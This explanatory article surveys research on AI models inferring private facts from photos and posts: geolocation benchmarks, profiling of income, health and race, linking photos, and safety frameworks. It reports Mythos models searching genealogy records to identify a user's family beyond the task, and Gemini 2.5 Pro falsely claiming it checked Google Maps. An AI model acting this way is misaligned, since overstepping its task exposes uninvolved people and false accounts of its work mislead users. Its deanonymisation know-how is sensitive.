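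Legible text is often the best clue if the model knows what the text refers to. One of the photos in Anthropic's test showed a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 combined the name with other clues and correctly placed the pub in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5, after some confusion, chose Melbourne, Australia.

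In the last step, the model writes the place's latitude and longitude as text. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 km, so the model needs roughly two correct decimal places to come within a kilometre. If it has recognised only the city, the best it can do is give the coordinates of the city centre.

Search tools can help a model locate a photo, but they do not always do so. *GEO-Detective* (2026) describes an agent that adapts its strategy to the photo's difficulty and can run a reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models web search as they explored Street View scenes. Seven improved on one set of locations and only four on another. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its score on the first set, largely because it stopped declining to answer, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used its limited number of steps on searches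 and scored zero. *Where on Earth?* (2025) reports that neither search nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helps when a photo contains few clues.

### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

Anthropic took its photos from a public Flickr collection, removed those whose location nobody could identify, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest across continents. The models had no tools. Anthropic compared their results with published results from GeoGuessr players in three divisions, who had worked with different photos.

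| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Players, Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | – |
| Players, Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Players, Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

Kimi K3's median error is 385 km, about the same as Sonnet 5's and about twice Opus 5's. Half of its guesses were closer than that, and the most accurate ones matter most to someone trying to find a person's street. On those guesses, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, comes close to Opus 5.

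People who post often are easier to find than single-photo figures suggest. If Mythos Preview's guesses were independent, ten photos from one neighbourhood would yield on average two or three guesses within a kilometre of the right place. The wrong guesses would probably be scattered across the map, so the ones that agreed would stand out. In practice they are not independent, because ten photos of the same featureless street can all mislead a model in the same way.

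Anthropic concludes that frontier models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at placing outdoor photos. Its chart of the results, *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, plots the human medians next to the models' scores, which makes the comparison look more direct than it is. The human players could turn and move around in Street View, so they had more information than a single photo provides. But people tend to upload photos of things worth photographing to Flickr, while a random stretch of road may have nothing distinctive on it. The second difference may well matter more, because an older model, GPT-4.1, did considerably better on Flickr photos than on street-level images.

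Mao and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. GeoGuessr does not publish its scoring rule, but players and researchers have worked out an approximation:

S(d) = 5000 · exp(−10d / D)

Here d is the error in kilometres and D, for the world map, is about 14,917 km. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, or an error of 70 km. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 23 models, averaged 4,352 points, or 207 km. Its score rose to 4,646 points (about 110 km) when the researchers prevented it from moving along the road. Taking the better of two guesses favours the humans, though they had only a minute per round. The researchers did not test the Mythos models, so it is unknown whether those models would beat the finalists. Casapu thinks only a handful of players can still outperform the top models.

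Some of the Flickr photos may have been in the models' training data along with their locations. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on pictures newer than the training data and got a similar distribution of errors, so the models probably hadn't mainly memorized individual photos. They may still have memorized the places, because a square looks much the same in a new photo as in an old one. This hardly matters for the person in the picture, since a model that recognizes the square can locate her without having any information about her.

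### Why the scores differ so much

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections of photos. In a collection that imitates social media posts, where about 85% of the photos contain text, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. It placed only 23% and 19% that closely in two collections from Flickr. Mythos Preview reached 24% a year later on a different set of Flickr photos, not far above GPT-4.1's Flickr scores, so the 61% probably reflects easy photos more than an exceptional model.

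It is also less precise than it looks. All 25 models have whole-number percentages on the social-media-style collection, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 of its 1,000 photos. The margin of error would then be about ten percentage points. GPT-4.1 scored 12% on the fourth collection, which contains street-level images. Grainge and colleagues say that guesses there counted as correct if they were within 100 km, but 1 km seems more likely. With a 100 km threshold, GPT-4.1 nano would have been correct only once in 500 attempts, even though it named the right country for 47% of photos across the collections.

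Many real posts show a face or a home. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) staged 500 such photos in California, including selfies in public places, houses without people, and people at home. They counted a guess as precise if it was within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define precise location. GPT-5's first guess was precise for 17% of the photos and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 20%, compared with 6% for 268 people with little experience of the task. When GPT-5 could name three places, at least one was precise for 22% of the photos.

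The average share of precise guesses was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for public portraits, and another 3 points lower for pictures showing both a person and a home. Ordinary selfies may be even harder to locate, because the researchers deliberately included features such as house numbers and licence plates in the test pictures.

All the photos in this test came from six areas of California, so a model that named the right city was already fairly close. GPT-5's median error of 4.4 km is therefore not comparable to Mythos Preview's 37 km, which was on photos from the whole world. The inexperienced humans also had a median error of 37 km, but on the California photos.

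As with CLIP, measured accuracy depends on the distance threshold. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models on KoreaGEO, a collection of 1,080 Street View images from South Korea. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 67% of the images within 100 km of their true location, 42% within 20 km, 16% within 1 km and 3.5% within 100 metres.

Models decline to place some photos. GPT-4o gave an address for only 13% of the Californian photos, but nearly half of those answers were within 564 metres, perhaps because it answered only the easy ones. When Luo and colleagues asked again, telling the model to work through the visual clues first, it answered 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered and placed 12% of them within 564 metres. The unanswered photos were therefore harder on average, but the model could already have placed some of them precisely.

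Refusals can even reverse a ranking. In the comparison by Grainge and colleagues, o4-mini came 18th of 25 on the social-media-style photos, after failing to give coordinates for 61% of photos across the four collections. When the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 location tests in June 2025, o4-mini-high, the same model with more reasoning, came first. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google Lens, a standard tool for such searches, beat most of the other models. In GeoGuesser Bench, Grok 4.3 averaged 1,547 points over 80 locations but 4,419 on the ones it answered.

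*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang et al., 2026) compared 14 models with human judgements of how precisely a model should reveal a given picture's location. In sensitive contexts, the models often revealed more than people considered appropriate.

### What captions and posts add

People usually post photos with some text. For KoreaGEO, Wang and colleagues had o3 write two captions for each picture in the style of a social media post. One described the mood or activity without naming a place. Adding this caption made little difference. Gemini's share of guesses within a kilometre of the true location rose from 16% to 17%, and several other models did worse than with the picture alone. The other caption named the place, which raised Gemini's share to 56%.

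The second caption makes the task closer to reading an address than to inferring one. Still, 44% of Gemini's answers were more than a kilometre off, because a model must also locate the named place.

Anthropic tested text without pictures, using GeoText, a collection of geotagged tweets from 2010. Anthropic gave the models one week of posts from each of 1,697 users, with codes in place of their names. The models had to find each user's home, defined as the centre of the small area from which the person tweeted most. They could search the web, but a monitor rejected any search that contained a code or text copied from a post.

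The median error ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, with Kimi K3 in between at 26.4 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, would have given 727 km. Memory is an unlikely explanation, because the models did no better than such a guess when they received only the codes. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the users (8%) within a kilometre of home. Anthropic sorted them by what had given them away:

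| What gave the location away | Users |
|---|---|
| Campus buildings, named venues, street names or postcodes | 95 |
| Only dialect, slang and topics such as local television, transit lines and sports teams | 17 |
| Probably luck: the model named the centre of a metropolitan area and the user lived nearby | 23 |

The 17 are the clearest cases of inference and make up 1% of all users. At that rate, a model could trace 10,000 of every million users to within a kilometre even though they never mentioned a street or a venue. This extrapolation is rough because the result pools six models and comes from one old collection of mostly American tweets. A single model would find fewer people, but Anthropic suspects that its restrictions on searching lowered the scores.

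Anthropic had asked the models only for a location, but they also regularly tried to work out who the user was. One user had written a memorial post for a grandmother that included her surname. Both Mythos models searched surname or genealogy records for it and found the family's metropolitan area, which was 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Anthropic did not intend this inference, which could have exposed relatives who had posted nothing.

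### The pull of famous places

Models are better at recognising some parts of the world than others. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) reports average accuracy of 48.8% for developed regions and 41.7% for less developed ones. In *Where on Earth?*, a benchmark of 810 images, scores were up to 42.7% higher in some areas than others. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites research in which models did much worse on photos from Africa and tended to place them in richer countries. Anthropic balanced its photos across continents, but a median for the whole set can hide such gaps.

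KoreaGEO shows the same pattern inside one country. The models placed 37% of urban scenes within 20 km but only 14% of rural ones, and their wrong guesses clustered around Seoul. A quarter of the pictures are from Seoul, and nearly all of the city lies within 20 km of its centre. Always guessing the centre of Seoul would therefore place about 25% of the pictures within 20 km, plus any from nearby towns. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 scored 28% and 29%, so the pictures may have added almost nothing to their accuracy at that distance.

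This bias can make a weak model look strong. The small GPT-4.1 nano placed 97% of the pictures from Seoul within 20 km, while the much more capable o3 placed 78%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models answering "Seoul" too often.

A slight imbalance in the training data can produce a large one in a model's answers. Suppose 100 streets of identical apartment blocks are split almost evenly between Seoul and Daejeon, and a model gives each street a 51% chance of being in Seoul. If it always outputs the most probable city, it will answer "Seoul" all 100 times. A similar bias probably led Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to wrongly choose the Stags Head in New Zealand, which is the better-known pub of that name.

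People in small towns and poorer countries are harder to find, which gives them some protection. But the model is also more likely to place them in the wrong location, and an investigator who trusts it could look for them there.

### Reasons that do not match the answers

When a model explains a guess, it usually lists roofs, plants and road signs, much as Casapu does. Talreja and colleagues measured how well these lists agree with the experts' lists. They used a judge model to compare each point in one explanation with all the points in the other, then combined the results into an F1 score from 0 to 100.

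| Who wrote the explanation | F1 score | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 57 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 24 | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 22 | 64% |
| A language model that knew the place but had no picture | 18 | – |

The two small open-weight models named the right country for about 60% of the photos, so they must have used information from the pictures. Yet their explanations matched the experts' explanations hardly better than those of a language model that had been given the location and had made up plausible clues for it.

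A low score does not prove that a reason is false, because the judge had no access to the picture and true clues that the expert left out received no credit. Even the experts scored only 57 when compared with one another. The judge's scores also differed from human grades by about 12 points per explanation, as much as the gap between the experts and the best model, although these errors partly cancel out over 800 explanations.

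Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a bus stop in Ukraine but claimed to have confirmed the exact location on Google Maps, which it could not access. It placed a Czech road in Germany because of a bollard that it described as the standard German design. Other models cited signs that were not in the picture or uninformative details such as a blue sky. They also tended to miss small details that the experts used, such as the yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama.

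James Hays, one of the researchers, has worked on locating photos by computer since 2008. He asks why the details that models invent so often fit the correct answer, since a model that reasoned from a nonexistent bollard should be wrong more often. Hays believes the models recognise a country from many features at once and then go "hunting for evidence" to support the answer.

Whether the clues a model writes down contribute to its answer may depend on whether it writes them before or after that answer. The explanations in GeoRC tended to start with the conclusion and justify it afterwards. Luo and colleagues had models work through the clues before answering, which improved their guesses even on photos they had not previously refused to locate. The share of GPT-4.1's guesses that fell within 564 metres of the true location rose from 17% to 21%, and Claude Opus 4's rose from 24% to 31%. Clues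 written first can therefore contribute to the answer, even if they are not the whole basis for it.

Luo and colleagues listed the clues that models cite most often when locating photos of homes and of people at home, including architecture, vegetation, lighting, licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins. The list comes from the models' own explanations, so it shows which clues they mention but is weaker evidence of which ones they use. Cropping a cited clue out of a photo may therefore not stop a model from working out where the photo was taken.

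In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues hid the important text in 120 photos of Korean shopping and leisure areas. The share of photos that Gemini placed within a kilometre of the true location fell from 23% to 18%, and GPT-4.1 mini's share halved from 8% to 4%. But o3's share fell only from 17% to 16%, a difference of one photo, so nearly all the photos it had placed correctly must have contained enough other clues.

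## Health, ethnicity and personal circumstances from images

Many of the clues that show where a photo was taken also reveal something about its owner. A licence plate helps identify the state, and the car gives some idea of the owner's income.

In 2024, Tömekçe and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could infer personal attributes from pictures posted to Reddit forums on topics like bedrooms, dogs and travel. They first labelled each picture with whatever they could work out about the user who posted it, using only the picture and web searches, with no time limit. They then read the user's last 100 comments and dropped every label that the comments contradicted. That left 554 labels for eight attributes, including sex, age, income and education.

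Only about a tenth of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V was right on 76% of the remaining labels. Across the whole collection, it was most accurate on sex (94.5%) and least accurate on income (46%). Gemini-Pro scored only 52% on sex, mostly because it often answered that it could not infer sex from a room with nobody in it.

These figures cover only photos in which a careful human had already found personal information, so they don't show how many ordinary photos reveal it. The method also could not identify cues that a model detects but people miss. The researchers left out race and mental health for ethical reasons. The models are now outdated, but the difference in effort still matters. Labelling took about 40 hours of human work, while GPT-4V took five minutes and $12 in fees. Most people's photos had been safe from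 such scrutiny mainly because nobody would spend the time.

### Ten photos of one person

Later studies gave models several photos of the same person. For *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each chose ten photos that hinted at their circumstances and supplied the correct answers for 12 attributes, including age, income, health, daily routine and personality type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.7 out of 100 when given all ten photos and a carefully written prompt.

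The researchers then built a system called HolmesEye, in which a vision-language model describes each photo and compares the photos in groups of three. A language model sorts the findings by attribute, queries the vision-language model for anything still missing, and makes the final inferences. With Claude, the average rose to 90.5. Health rose from 81 to 88 and income from 79 to 94. People who profiled 50 of the volunteers averaged 75.5 and took more than three times as long.

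Comparing photos helped most with occupation. Without it, the occupation score fell from 94 to 80, while the average fell only to 85. Someone wearing a lab coat in one photo could be at a costume party, but that is unlikely if they wear it in three photos taken in different places.

The scoring is generous, though. For personality, the volunteers gave a four-letter type, and a judge model awarded points in steps of 25. If each letter is worth 25 points, random guessing averages 50, so Claude's 59 without HolmesEye is only 9 points above chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-scoring model tested, also judged the answers on personality, occupation, region and age. Some volunteers submitted similar public pictures instead of their own. The models tested also include Llama 3.1 405B and QwQ-32B, which their developers released as text-only models, so it is unclear how they processed the photos.

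Claude scored 62 with five photos, 72.5 with seven, 79.7 with ten and 80.1 with eleven. The volunteers had chosen ten photos to cover 12 attributes together, so leaving out five removed clues that had been included on purpose. Scores would probably rise more slowly and for longer with an ordinary album, which has more photos but fewer clues in each. The test used 50 people, yet the ten-photo scores of all four models match their scores for the full 251 to the decimal, so the scores for different numbers of photos may come from different groups.

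### Profiles of invented people

Researchers can avoid the ethical problems of real photos by generating images for invented people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, did this to build a benchmark called PRISM (a test set for a model named Safe-LLaVA has the same name). For each person, a language model writes a profile with 12 attributes, then life events, then social media posts about those events. Another step turns each post into a description, and an image generator makes a picture from that description. The benchmark has more than 500 invented people.

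Six models inferred the attributes twice, once from the text alone and once from the text and pictures together. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are the averages over the six models:

| Attribute | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 93 |
| Age | 7 | 44 |
| Appearance | 4 | 29 |
| Occupation | 59 | 72 |
| Health | 35 | 43 |
| Religion | 49 | 53 |
| Income | 1 | 2 |
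| Hobbies | 70 | 62 |

The pictures contributed less to the scores for sex than the jump suggests. Random guessing would score about 50, so models that scored 19 must often have given no usable answer. Compared with random guessing, the pictures added about 43 points. For income, GPT-4o scored 0.1 here and 73 on the volunteers' photos, almost certainly because the two studies label and score income differently.

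For health and religion, which people are more likely to want to keep private, adding pictures raised scores by only a few points over the posts alone. In a smaller comparison, 20 computer science students averaged 37 points across all attributes, while Gemini averaged 54. But the students beat all four models in the comparison on education and relationship status, and matched Gemini on health.

Testing models on PRISM's pictures is also partly circular. A generator illustrating the life of a devout or wealthy person will draw on common ideas of what such a life looks like, and another model that has learned the same associations can use them to infer the attribute. Models from the Qwen and Doubao families helped create the data and were then tested on it. A high score therefore shows that a model can recover the attributes used to generate a picture, but the result may not carry over to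 real photographs, where a devout person's kitchen may look like anyone else's.

### Why linking matters more than any one clue

A single clue rarely singles anyone out. Suppose a city has a million adults, and three anonymous photos show that whoever took them works in a hospital (1 adult in 50), has a child at a certain school (1 in 1,000) and uses an insulin pump (1 in 400). Separately, the photos point to groups of 20,000, 1,000 and 2,500 people. If all three come from one person and the three facts are independent, the expected number of other people who fit is

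1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/400 = 0.05

so the photographer is probably the only one. Linking also carries facts from one photo to another. The insulin pump reveals nothing about anyone in particular until a second photo, with the same kitchen tiles, shows a face or a name. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) calls privacy leakage "compositional" for this reason.

In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models on privacy tasks, some of which require this kind of linking. They invented 40 people and made ten images for each, linked by identifiers such as faces, fingerprints and names. A model might have to decide whether two images belong to the same person, match a known fact to the right individual, or follow a chain from a face to a place to an identity.

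| Model | Score on all linking and reasoning tasks | Score on answered questions | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight) | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

When GPT-5 answered, it was right about as often as the other three models, but its refusals make it look like the weakest of the four. It refused more often when it reasoned for longer, declining 30% of questions at the lowest setting and 68% at the highest. Explicit instructions to link the evidence step by step raised its score on the English tasks from 52% to 57%. GPT-5's refusals restrain only the people who use it, and a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, also scored 87%.

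Because the people in the benchmark are invented, a model cannot recall them from its training data, so a correct link must come from the images. The benchmark is a poor guide to how often real albums contain linkable clues, because the researchers put the clues there. Linking photos correctly is also easier among 40 people than in a large population. A model that wrongly links two strangers' photos 1% of the time will, on average, confuse a person with 0.4 of the 39 others in the benchmark, but with 10,000 people in a city of a million.

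### Sex and age from the retina

People can usually see a clue in an everyday photo once someone explains it, but some medical images contain information that nobody has been able to point out in the image.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, and their AUC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for smoking. An AUC of 0.97 means that, given a man's retina and a woman's, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time.

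The average error for systolic blood pressure was 11 mmHg, which is less impressive. Guessing the mean blood pressure for everyone would give an average error of only about 14 mmHg, assuming a standard deviation of 18 mmHg, which is plausible for adults.

The results on age and sex have held up. In *The German National Cohort*, seven networks estimated age to within about three years. A 2026 model described in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* reduced the error to 2.85 years. People whose retinas looked older than their actual age also had different risks of cardiovascular disease, cancer and death, so the model's errors carry some information about health.

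Training such a network no longer takes much skill. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one that researchers built without writing code. It identified sex with 86.5% accuracy on images similar to its training images but 78.6% on images from elsewhere, so its accuracy depended partly on which collection the images came from.

It is still uncertain which features the networks respond to. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlight the fovea (the centre of sharp vision), the optic disc and the blood vessels, but they do not show whether the information lies in a colour, an angle or a thickness. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, researchers studying the population of Kumejima, a Japanese island, tried to explain the difference between the sexes with features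 measured on colour photographs of the retina, such as the angles of blood vessels and the intensity of colours. In a later study, they still describe the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. Image generators can also reproduce the difference. In *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026), sex and age were almost perfectly predictable from one generator's synthetic retinas.

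An ordinary selfie does not show the retina, so this kind of inference mainly concerns people whose optician or clinic has photographed theirs. They agreed to an eye examination and may not expect the image to reveal whether they smoke.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 on chest X-rays, including ones from other hospitals, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that such images do not reveal race.

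The researchers first tested whether patient characteristics or differences between machines and hospital locations explained the networks' ability to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race well when trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location.

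Next they damaged the X-rays to find out which part of the image mattered.

| What the researchers did | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Removed the bone density information | about 0.95 (for Black patients) |
| Shrank the image to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Kept only one ninth of the image | almost unchanged in most cases |
| Added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred it | 0.64–0.72 |
| Covered the areas that heat maps highlighted | at least 0.67 |
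| Shrank it to 4 × 4 pixels | above chance |

Networks could also recognise race from images put through a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and edges. They could do so even when high-pass filtering had removed any anatomy that a person could make out.

Tests like these would expose a cue confined to one place, such as a hospital's marker in the corner, but they revealed none. Information that remains in most ninths of an image must be spread across it, which fits texture or contrast better than the shape of a particular bone. Some of it must also be very coarse, because it remains in a 4 × 4 image, which contains only 16 brightness values.

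One later explanation is that networks recognise race through other traits. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, even at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting known confounders, characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations, and using these as a shortcut.

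That may be right for ultrasound, but the question remains open for X-rays, where race predictions did transfer between hospitals and the confounders that Gichoya and colleagues measured explained little. They acknowledge that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. Since race is a social category, a combination of many weak signals is more plausible than a single anatomical mark. The difference matters little to patients, whose race can be inferred from the image either way, but it matters to developers who want to remove the information, because they cannot mask a cue that is everywhere in the image.

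### General models on medical images

All these networks had learned from labelled examples of the trait. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and the accompanying reports, without demographic labels. They attached a simple classifier to its internal vectors and tested it on 480 X-rays. The AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognising patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. Three experienced radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

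CheXzero also missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps were larger than the radiologists'. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the vectors may explain this. If so, it would be a silent inference with medical consequences, but the two findings do not prove that this information causes the gaps. The model could also miss more disease in a group whose illnesses look different or appear less often in its training data.

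General chatbots do much worse when simply asked. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LMOD+*, gave about 20 open models images of eyes and asked for the patient's sex and age group. Ten of the models scored exactly 50% on sex, probably because they gave the same answer for everyone. Three scored 0%, which must reflect unusable answers, since a model would have to tell the sexes apart to be wrong every time. With four age groups, the best model scored 35% and most scored close to 25%.

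In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (March 2026), Güler, Kraus and colleagues tested five leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on X-rays of 50 broken wrists. The models identified the patient's sex correctly 44–64% of the time, while always answering "male" would have scored 56%. With only 50 patients, even 64% could easily be luck. The models' age estimates were off by 13 to 21 years on average. The cases came from a public teaching website that lists each patient's age and sex, but the models evidently did not recall these details.

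Qin and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so their conclusion that the models have no detectable demographic bias on such images is too broad. As with the speech models and Parkinson's disease, the vectors may contain information that does not appear in the answers.

### Sexual orientation and politics from faces

Personal information is easy to extract from the feature vectors that models produce for faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could identify gender with about 99.9% accuracy from the features of most of the general models tested, including CLIP and LLaVA. People can usually see gender in a face too, and the dispute is over traits that a face does not openly show.

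Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, used photos of white Americans from a dating site. Given one photo each of a gay and a heterosexual person, their classifier correctly identified which person was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Human judges were correct 61% and 54% of the time. With five photos of each person, the classifier's accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women.

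Those figures describe pairs in which exactly one person is gay. Wang and Kosinski also simulated a group of 1,000 men, each with at least five photos, of whom 70 were gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, almost seven times the rate in the whole group, but the other 53 were heterosexual.

Wang and Kosinski (2018), who trained a classifier to predict sexual orientation from facial photographs, suggested that prenatal hormones shape both the face and sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) replied in *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* that the classifier could be responding to how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that answers to seven yes-or-no questions about things like make-up, hair length and glasses could identify which of two women was a lesbian about 70% of the time,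 almost as often as the classifier. They also noted that the angle of a selfie changes the apparent shape of the face.

A replication by Leuner (2019), *Machine Learning Models Are Capable of Predicting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, complicates both accounts. A model that received only heavily blurred photos still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Much of the signal therefore lies in colours and brightness, which have little to do with bone structure. But changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and head pose did not alter the models' predictions, so those habits cannot be the whole explanation. All these photos came from dating sites, where people choose pictures to attract a certain kind of partner, so the results do not show what a passport photo would reveal.

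The argument over inferring political orientation followed a similar course, but here researchers did control the photos. *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation From Naturalistic Facial Images* (Kosinski, 2021) used over a million profile pictures from Facebook and a dating site. The classifier correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs, and in 69% when both people had the same age, sex and ethnicity. Predictions based on head pose alone were 58% accurate.

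Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) then photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and a fixed pose. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the correlation between the classifier's predictions and people's political views was r = 0.22. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of random pairs that the classifier ranks correctly is

½ + arcsin(r)/π = ½ + 0.22/3.14 ≈ 57%

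This is not directly comparable with the 69%, because random pairs include people with nearly identical views. Even so, it suggests that a good part of the earlier accuracy came from how people posed, groomed themselves and chose their pictures, though a weak signal seems to remain in the face itself. The distinction hardly matters to someone profiling strangers online, because the pictures available are the ones people chose.

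### Age and illness in a face

Evidence on health is newer and less disputed. *FaceAge* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to estimate age from 58,851 photos of presumably healthy people. The researchers applied it to photos of more than 6,000 cancer patients, who looked about five years older than they were. Many of the training photos showed public figures, so lighting and make-up may account for some of that gap. But among the patients, those who looked older also tended to die sooner, which lighting and make-up cannot easily explain. When doctors predicted which terminally ill patients would live another six months, access to the network's estimate raised their AUC from 0.74 to 0.80.

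A doctor can usefully make such an estimate with a patient's consent, but a life insurer could apply the same method to a profile picture. The network was built only for this task, and the photo benchmarks for general models give little indication of whether a chatbot could do the same. HolmesEye's tests and PRISM include health, but they use self-selected or invented pictures. Neither they nor the tests by Tömekçe and colleagues cover sexual orientation or political views.

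## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations catch it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and usually determines which safeguards the developer must add. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run such tests under written safety frameworks. None of these frameworks has a category for inferring facts about people, although Anthropic measured this ability in September 2026 with much the same methods.

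### From threat model to safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI model to cause harm and how. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "novice" with basic technical training gets enough help to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Experts then write test questions about the stages such a person would have to complete, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

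The next step is elicitation, or getting the model to show the most it can do. OpenAI uses the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, with the ordinary model, or with a research version trained to answer dangerous questions directly. The company still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to use a model.

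What counts is how much the model adds:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches a preset score, an internal committee weighs the evidence and can order slower tests, such as laboratory studies. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model the company rated Critical, in September 2026, for its hacking ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which should warn the company if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

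The same procedure would work for inference about people. The threat could be a stalker with no special skills who wants to find a home from a photo. In the Californian test by Luo and colleagues, inexperienced people came within 564 metres for 6% of the photos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 20%. A stalker who copied the model's answer would get that close about 14 percentage points more often. Researchers can already supply the threat model, the task and the measurement, but no framework sets a threshold for the result or prescribes a safeguard.

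### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a chapter on safety for the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers who sign the code must draw up their own list of possible systemic risks, starting from the broad types in the code's appendix.

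| Document | Risk categories | Inference about people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Absent |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Absent |
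| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Absent |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Public health; safety; public security; fundamental rights; society as a whole | Could fall under fundamental rights |

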